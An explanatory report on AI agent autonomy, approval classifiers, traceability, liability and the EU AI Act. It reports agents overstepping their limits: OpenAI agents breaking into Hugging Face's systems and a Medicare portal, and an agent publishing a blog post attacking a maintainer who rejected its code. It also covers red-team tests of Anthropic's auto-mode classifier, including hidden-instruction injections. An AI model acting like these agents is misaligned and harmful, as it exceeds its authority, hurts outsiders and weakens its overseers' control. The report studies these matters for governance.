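An agent would have to get each step right 99.98 per cent of the time to complete 50 steps 99 per cent of the time. How often it can recover from a mistake depends on the feedback it gets after each action. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may get an error message in the next round and fix it, but a shopping agent that picks a stove with the wrong gas fitting gets an order confirmation, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

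A person can improve the odds without checking every step. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If she checks only the finished job and sends the agent back to the beginning when there is a mistake, the job will take about 83 steps on average (50 ÷ 0.605). If she checks after every ten steps and has the agent redo only those ten when there is a mistake, it will take about 55 (50 ÷ 0.904). This assumes that she catches every mistake and that the agent can undo its work. A payment or a database deletion may be impossible to undo, which is a reason to check such steps individually beforehand.

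### Autonomy as a setting

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, however capable it is. Their example is an agent that researches the effect of generative AI on the American economy, using the same model and tools at each of five levels of autonomy. At the first level, the user runs the project and the agent suggests search terms. At the second, they divide the work, and the user might keep the data analysis. At the third, the agent does the research but consults the user about which questions to pursue. At the fourth, it stops only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. At the fifth, the user can read a log and press an emergency off switch.

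Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, reached a similar view at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate an agent twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows. The capability rating limits how high the permission rating can be. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

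The DRCF has a five-step spectrum too, running from "tool" to "autonomous actor". The three scales look alike side by side, although the rows match only roughly:

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | DRCF: the kind of system | Zheng and colleagues: the person's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Hands on |
| 2 | Collaborator | Assistant | Instructions on |
| 3 | Consultant | Operator | Eyes on |
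| 4 | Approver | Collaborator | Mind on |
| 5 | Observer | Autonomous actor | Mind off |

The same label or level number can mean different things on different scales. "Operator" is the person in charge on Feng and colleagues' scale but a fairly independent program on the DRCF's. A level 2 agent does its own share of the work on Feng and colleagues' scale but is only allowed to advise on ExxonMobil's. The DRCF's higher levels also add memory and initiative, so its scale partly measures ability. The DRCF placed most systems in use in March 2026 at the assistant or operator level and called the top two levels mostly theoretical.

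ExxonMobil's two examples show how a company might use the separate ratings. One system finds gaps in drilling data and can start jobs to fill them. It could do this unsupervised (C4), but a bad repair job can corrupt other data, so a person approves the important steps (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but is only allowed to advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company also limits each component of the data system to three or four reasoning steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a chain of four succeeds about 96 per cent of the time.

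Both schemes have trouble keeping ability out of the measurement. Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent without help and then adding help until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, so an agent that could finish alone would get the top rating even if its developer had made it ask permission at every step. Zheng and colleagues' ceiling has the opposite problem, because it lets a simple pattern-recognition program run only when a person calls on it. The rule would have stopped Robodebt, but it would also prohibit spam filters, which have run automatically for decades, mostly without harm. Zheng and colleagues do say elsewhere that a less capable system can have more freedom if its scope is narrow, which fits the spam filter better.

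### How much people delegate

The companies that sell agents have the most detailed records of how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action but let them turn approval off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until Claude stops.)

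Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise anyway, because users who approve each action can refuse one instead of interrupting. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight, such as the 17 per cent in which Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may be those who trusted the agent from the start, in which case experience changed them less than it appears.

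The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already handle more independence than people were giving them.

Anthropic also sampled about a million tool calls made by its customers' own agents. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, but this is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, but the risk accumulates over a long task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a third of 50-call tasks would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated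 in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to carry them out. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. People who knew the subject well tended to delegate more with each instruction, which led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

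The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of conversations with Claude, distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user and the model work on it together. In the Claude app, automation rose from 43 per cent of use in the first report, in February 2025, to about 49 per cent in the September report, then fell to 45 per cent in data from that November. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, automation made up 77 per cent of use. The difference is partly explained by the fact that a business that has written a program to send Claude the same kind of task repeatedly has already decided to delegate it.

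All these figures are one vendor's data on its own products, and the vendor's own model did much of the sorting. Independent evidence suggests that agents at work had less autonomy than these figures imply. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents for real use, and reported in late 2025 that 68 per cent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the chance of an error within ten steps is about one in ten.

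### Software that approves software

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, in which a separate classifier automatically checks each tool call and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. In an October update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and that large organisations would get notice before the change applied to them.

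Anthropic's main argument was that approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97 per cent of requests to run a command. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company tested what happened when one wasn't. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's reported totals imply this breakdown:

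| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Skitka's students had shown much the same weakness when using a far simpler machine.

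The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful programmers are with systems they depend on. It also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

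Outside firms also tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research attacked it with made-up dangerous actions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in that test.

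Rejection rates suggest that the problem was partly what people had to approve. Users rejected only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. A programmer can judge a plan against what she wanted, but a single command often looks like the many others she has seen that day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

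### Shoppers want the comparison, not the purchase

Shoppers are far more cautious than programmers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent work by the DRCF, cites a survey in which 66 per cent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order. Ordering might use the same model and loop as price comparison, with one extra tool call at the end.

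Surveys by companies that serve online sellers found a similar pattern. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports that 58 per cent of consumers surveyed by the logistics firm Radial were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6 per cent had done so, and 53 per cent would want to approve any purchase. Chain Store Age also reports a ChannelEngine survey in which 58 per cent of shoppers had used AI to research products, while 17 per cent felt comfortable completing a purchase through it. The questions differed, so the range from 11 to 58 per cent probably reflects the wording as well as opinion.

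This caution may fade with use, as it apparently did among programmers. But shopping mistakes can be harder to undo, because a shopper may have to argue with a retailer about a refund, while a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Lewis Silkin also cites a survey in which 60 per cent of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. An agent that got 99 orders in 100 right would make at least one mistake for about 39 per cent of its customers within 50 orders, and would lose many of them if consumers did as they said.

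### Whether useful advisers become agents

People argued about whether AI should act or only advise long before anyone could buy an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who worried about superintelligent machines for overlooking what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it with alternatives, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Since the calculation is the hard part, Karnofsky thought people could have most of the benefit of a very capable system without letting it act.

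Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers he was criticising, replied that showing people a plan protects them only if they can judge it. A driver can see that a route goes into a lake, but a biologist shown a 5,000-step design for a new organism might have no better option than to trust it, so her approval would add little protection. The reply is persuasive for very complicated plans, but it does not show that most useful advice is that hard to judge. Claude Code's users, for example, evidently found much to reject in its plans.

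The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a person who approves every step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argued that acting makes a system smarter, because an agent can choose which experiment to run or which data to collect, and learn from the result. Coding agents partly support this, since much of their success comes from running a program and seeing what breaks. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. But adoption was voluntary, so the busiest teams may have been the most eager to switch.

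How strong the economic pressure is depends on the value of the check it would remove. A check is worth keeping when:

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the person catches × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a programmer's time costs £36 an hour and she spends ten seconds on each approval, so a check costs 10p. If 1 per cent of commands are wrong, each mistake costs £20 to repair, and she catches 14 per cent of them, a check saves less than 3p on average. She should drop it or find a better way of checking. Suppose instead that an agent is about to buy a non-refundable £400 ticket, and she would catch 80 per cent of mistakes. At the same error rate, the 10p check saves £3.20 on average. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Branwen's argument applies well to frequent, repairable actions and much less well to rare, expensive ones. The argument also leaves out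 harm to other people. A company that does not pay for such harm will remove checks that are worth keeping for everyone else.

In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler questioned the assumption that very broad ability must belong to a single agent. He expected it to come from many services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One might translate, another might design circuits, and some would develop new services. In his view, people could have nearly everything a superintelligent agent would offer without creating a machine that pursued its own goals indefinitely.

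ExxonMobil's data system looks rather like this, with separate components for finding gaps, reading logs and running repairs. But Zheng and colleagues rated the components at C3 and the whole system at C4, because a supervising program links them to achieve a larger goal. They conclude that reviewers must assess the combination. Limiting each service therefore doesn't guarantee limits on what the services do together, although the company still put a person between the diagnosis and the repair.

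In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Besides helping with research, it could act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was too high.

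Auto mode's classifier already does a simpler version of that second job, acting as a guardrail, though it is not built the way Bengio and colleagues propose. It makes automated decisions without pursuing any goal, so a system can decide without being an agent. A safe question-answering system could still become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve a goal and had other software carry out each answer. Auto-GPT did roughly this with GPT-4 in 2023. Preventing this requires controlling what people connect to the model, as well as designing the model carefully.

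In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They reasoned that the risk to people grows as users give up control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

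The proposal applies only to agents at the top of the scale, where even enthusiasts see danger, so it leaves most agents unaffected. Feng and colleagues also see few good uses for agents that give users no way to be involved, but mention closed simulations and problems so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues are right that risk rises with autonomy when other things are equal, but they usually aren't. An agent that sends meeting reminders unsupervised can do less damage than one that asks a tired administrator to approve a change to patients' records.

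### What breadth has to do with autonomy

Spam filters and ExxonMobil's engineering adviser show that an AI system can be general or autonomous without being both. But generality and autonomy rose together after 2023, and the loop helps explain why.

A narrow program can act alone only in situations its designers foresaw. If an airline moves a button or adds an unexpected question to a form, a scripted booking program stops. A general-purpose model can usually read the new page and carry on, so the same agent can work on thousands of websites that nobody prepared for it. This breadth makes it practical to automate long, varied jobs that used to need a person whenever something unexpected happened. It also makes approving each step more of a nuisance, since a 50-step job may need 50 approvals.

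Breadth makes permission harder to define as well. The owner of a spam filter can list everything it might do with a message, but a coding agent works through general tools that can do almost anything on the computer. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Only 5 per cent allowed every command, but another 43 per cent had a rule such as "allow Python". A Python program can delete files, send data abroad or run any of the commands the user had left off the list.

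## How people learn that a machine decided, and who answers for it

A programmer who lets Claude Code run Python knows that an agent is working for her, but the owner of a website it visits may not. If something breaks, outsiders may be unable to work out what happened. Whether users know that AI is involved is separate from whether the people affected know that a machine decided, and from whether outsiders can trace what it did.

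| | Does the user know AI is involved? | Does the affected person know a machine decided? | Can outsiders trace what it did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommender | Often not, as surveys have found | A stove maker whose product ranks too low to appear gets no notice | Rarely, because each visitor sees a different ranking |
| Automated loan refusal | Yes, because the user is the bank | Only if the bank tells her | Yes, if a regulator can get the bank's records |
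| Agent dealing with strangers | Yes, because the user gave it the task | Often not | Only if someone kept a log and can connect it to the agent |

Someone who doesn't realise that software chose the films she is shown usually loses little. Since 2024, the European Union (EU) has nevertheless required online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to publish the main criteria behind their recommendations. A loan applicant who doesn't realise that software made the decision loses more, because the bank knows how its software works and she sees only a letter. An AI agent can affect people who have no contract with its user or developer and don't know whom to ask.

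People can also know that a machine acted without knowing who was running it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh knew it was an agent but couldn't tell who was running it, and the person who later claimed to be its operator stayed anonymous.

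### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must normally send her an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The lender gives the main reasons in the notice or tells her that she can ask for them.

A lender that uses a scorecard can calculate the reasons. One method that the official guidance accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. If the woman who wanted £9,000 had applied to an American lender, the comparison might look like this, with invented numbers:

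| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Total | 105 | 145 | 40 |

The lender's notice would list missed payments first and debt second. If a missed payment is a mistake in her credit file, she now knows what to dispute. She still doesn't know whether a person considered her application, because the notice has to give the reasons for the refusal but doesn't have to say who or what made the decision.

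The subtraction also gets harder with machine learning, because the effect of one fact may depend on hundreds of others. Lenders can use software to estimate how much each fact contributed, but different methods can rank the reasons differently. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if they used an algorithm too complex to explain.

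### Public registers and European notices

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. Britain made such records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that only 33 had appeared by January 2025.

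A register describes systems rather than individual cases. A journalist can use it to learn that a benefits office uses a risk model, but a parent whose payments stop has to suspect an algorithm before she would think to look there. A register also depends on officials to list their own systems, including those that could embarrass them.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This covers a chatbot, but not a program that scores loan applications without conversing with the applicant.

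Organisations that use AI for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness or choosing job applicants, will have a separate duty to tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. That right refers to the same list of uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

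The notice covers systems that only help with a decision, so a bank can't avoid sending it by having an officer click "approve". But an applicant won't learn from the notice whether the officer opened her file. If nearly every lender uses such software, the notice may also become so familiar that few people read it.

### Making an agent traceable

A bank can notify everyone it refuses because it has their names and addresses, but an agent may deal with dozens of strangers in an hour. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for keeping track of agents. All three rely mainly on the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, because it can already see the agent's inputs and outputs.

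An identifier is a marker that the deployer attaches to what an agent sends. When the camper's shopping agent orders a stove, the marker could be a line in the request that the shop's software reads. The simplest identifier shows only that an agent placed the order. A more specific one could link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, its deployer, its permissions and perhaps its user. The shop could then turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. If several people reported the same agent for fraud, a regulator could look up its card and ask the deployer to investigate it or shut it down.

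Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with other software, and stopping the ones that look wrong. The check has to be immediate, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending limit. A deployer could also pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. A deployer can see some problems only by looking at many agents together. For example, thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could cause a crash, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

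Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so investigators can reconstruct events later. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and assesses how well they perform. A bias in its choices might show up only after years, or only when someone compares many companies, so the logs may have to outlast the agent.

The main objection is privacy. If an agent reads a woman's email, pays her bills and books her medical appointments, a full log of its work is close to a full record of her life. A government could obtain that record more easily than it could follow her around, because all the information passes through one company. Chan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher and giving regulators totals instead of individual records unless the regulators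 can show a compelling need.

Monitoring is easier to reconcile with privacy than logging, since a filter can block a forbidden payment without storing anything. But without logs, investigators have no records to examine. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google kept logs for 72 hours even under its "no-logging" terms for business customers, which would not help with a problem discovered two months later.

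Deployers also can't see every agent. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent on his own computer can leave out the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large operations of this kind, though they would miss small ones. Even where records exist, people may not keep up with them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents can document their own work automatically, which arguably makes them easier to follow than human agents, but that they operate too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

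### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had made public by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and platforms for automating office work. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 (56 per cent) were empty because the researchers found no public information. By default, most of the agents did not tell users or third parties that they were AI.

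The *Further Details* page on the AI Agent Index website adds that developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where a request came from. Browser agents often ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Companies defended this by arguing that the agent acts for a person, who would be free to open those pages. That argument is reasonable for one shopper reading one page, but the site's owner still can't tell a shopper's agent from any other program.

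These figures measure disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may run careful tests without publishing them. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had also reported plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions used different criteria, so they can't show whether disclosure got better or worse.

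### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The Australian government did not find out for almost three months. The timeline comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises documents released to parliament.

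| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) | The agent retrieved public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
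| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it | 97 |

The consequences appear to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and the files the agent saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

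OpenAI had the records it needed to reconstruct what its agent did, but it examined them only later, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and without that more conspicuous incident it might have found the Medicare breach later or not at all. Logs protect outsiders only if the company reads them and tells those outsiders what it finds.

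Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government. The company waited about four weeks after recording the incident, then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. The Australian side added to the delay by leaving the email unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had not detected the access.

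### Blame when nobody predicted the mistake

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of situation in 2004, arguing that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its maker may be unable to predict its behaviour and its operator may have no real chance to correct it. The machine can't take the blame either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

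The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The loan officer with sixty files in an afternoon is in this position if his name is on every refusal.

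In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, even though it should have expected people to lose concentration while watching a car drive itself.

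A common reply to Matthias is that the deployer is answerable even for mistakes it could not have predicted. Employers usually have to pay for harm their staff do at work, even if they chose and trained them carefully. A company that uses an unpredictable machine for its own benefit has accepted a similar risk. People can also escape accountability for predictable errors. Robodebt's errors were easy to predict, and officials still avoided the consequences for years.

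This reply works well for compensation, which can be owed without anyone deserving blame, but less well for crime. Hacking laws generally require that a person intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody did. If that is true, there may be no individual to prosecute for an act that could have put a human researcher in court.

### The chatbot at Air Canada

The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* tested whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt took the airline to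 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

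Air Canada was liable even though the chatbot had only given advice and Moffatt had bought the ticket himself, so a company doesn't escape liability just because a person takes the final step. Air Canada also argued that he should have checked the linked page. That would have made the customer the crumple zone, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so there was no doubt about what the chatbot had told him.

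The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada submitted little evidence in its defence. The tribunal also based liability on carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, leaving the customer to pay for a mistake that nobody predicted.

### Agents that act for their users

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which spoke for the airline, a personal agent acts for its user, and it may run on one company's model, inside another's app, and operate in a third company's shop. The DRCF's four regulators issued a joint statement about such agents in late 2026. Lewis Silkin quotes their position that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators also told businesses to consider how people will know that an agent is acting for them, how users give it permission, which commercial interests influence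 its recommendations, and how people can get mistakes corrected.

UK regulators' reply to Matthias is that companies are responsible for what their AI does, and they can punish companies that ignore this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies consumer law to an AI agent's conduct as it does to an employee's, and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Financial Conduct Authority holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible even if another company supplied the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

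The principle is harder to apply when there is more than one deployer. Suppose the camper's agent orders a stove with the wrong gas fitting. If the shop described the stove wrongly, the shop should pay. If the agent misread a correct description, the company that runs the agent is the obvious one to pay, but it may point out that the camper let the agent buy without asking her, or that another company's model made the error. The joint statement asks businesses to think about who is responsible in such cases but doesn't settle the question. Many respondents to the regulators' consultation wanted the companies to share responsibility and the consumer to have one simple way to complain.

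Settling such a dispute requires evidence. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises companies to specify in their contracts who can see records of what the user asked for, what the agent did and which controls were in place. It also recommends agreeing which updates, such as removing a confirmation step, need approval first.

In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (Malcolm, 2026), an ICO director advises users to check what an agent can do without asking and to start with limited access. The advice is sensible, but a company could cite a user's settings to blame her for its agent's mistake, even if she had not understood how much they allowed.

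An agent with access to someone's inbox can read messages from friends, patients or clients who have never heard of it and have no settings to check. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in November 2026, the CMA said the company had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO said Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. Those arrangements help Muse's users and the regulators, but neither lets a user's correspondents find out that an agent has read their messages.

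## Whether the law regulates the purpose, the model or the decision

Lawmakers have tried three ways of deciding when a company must notify people about its software or be held responsible for it. A law can apply because of a system's purpose, such as choosing job applicants; because of the model inside the system, whatever people use it for; or because software decided someone's case or had enough influence on the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates purposes and models, while data protection law and most American rules regulate decisions.

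### Why the EU rewrote its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and built it around a system's "intended purpose", the use the supplier states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The draft banned a few purposes and attached most of its duties to a list of high-risk ones, including hiring, lending and the award of public benefits. A supplier of CV-scoring software would have to test it, document it and make human oversight possible, while a supplier of a film recommender would have almost no duties.

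Regulating by purpose suited narrow products, because a company that trains a program on CVs knows what the program is for. But GPT-3 was already ten months old, and OpenAI could not list everything people might do with it. A developer that specified no high-risk purpose would have escaped the high-risk duties. A small firm that built a hiring product on GPT-3 would have had to meet all of them, although it could not inspect the training data or fix the model.

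National governments began adding rules on general-purpose AI to the draft in late 2021, and ChatGPT's release a year later made the gap in the draft more obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for legal requirements for the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. The compromise of December 2023 kept the list of purposes and added separate requirements for "general-purpose AI models". The Act became law in 2024.

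### What makes a model general-purpose in law

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. It does not have to match people at any of those tasks, so applying the legal category does not require settling the dispute over AGI.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start from the amount of computation in training. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers can estimate the figure like this:

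training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could do harm across the whole EU market. Three well-known models show where the lines fall:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Lower only |
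| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Lower only |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Both |

A model can pass the lower threshold and still be too narrow to qualify. The guidelines' example is a model that only transcribes speech, however much computation went into it.

The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

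Computation is a rough guide to ability. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the computation set as the upper threshold, yet the model was the basis for the reasoning model that DeepSeek used to challenge the leading American companies in January 2025. As training methods improve, more models below the threshold will be able to compete with the leading ones. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, and the factors it may consider include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, whereas testing a model's breadth requires a trained model.

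The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes, take the model off the market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. Amendments in July 2026 gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

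None of these duties limits how much authority a customer may give the model. A developer can comply with all of them while a bank uses the developer's model to refuse loans without human review. The purpose-based part of the Act covers that use but has not yet taken effect.

### High-risk uses and human oversight

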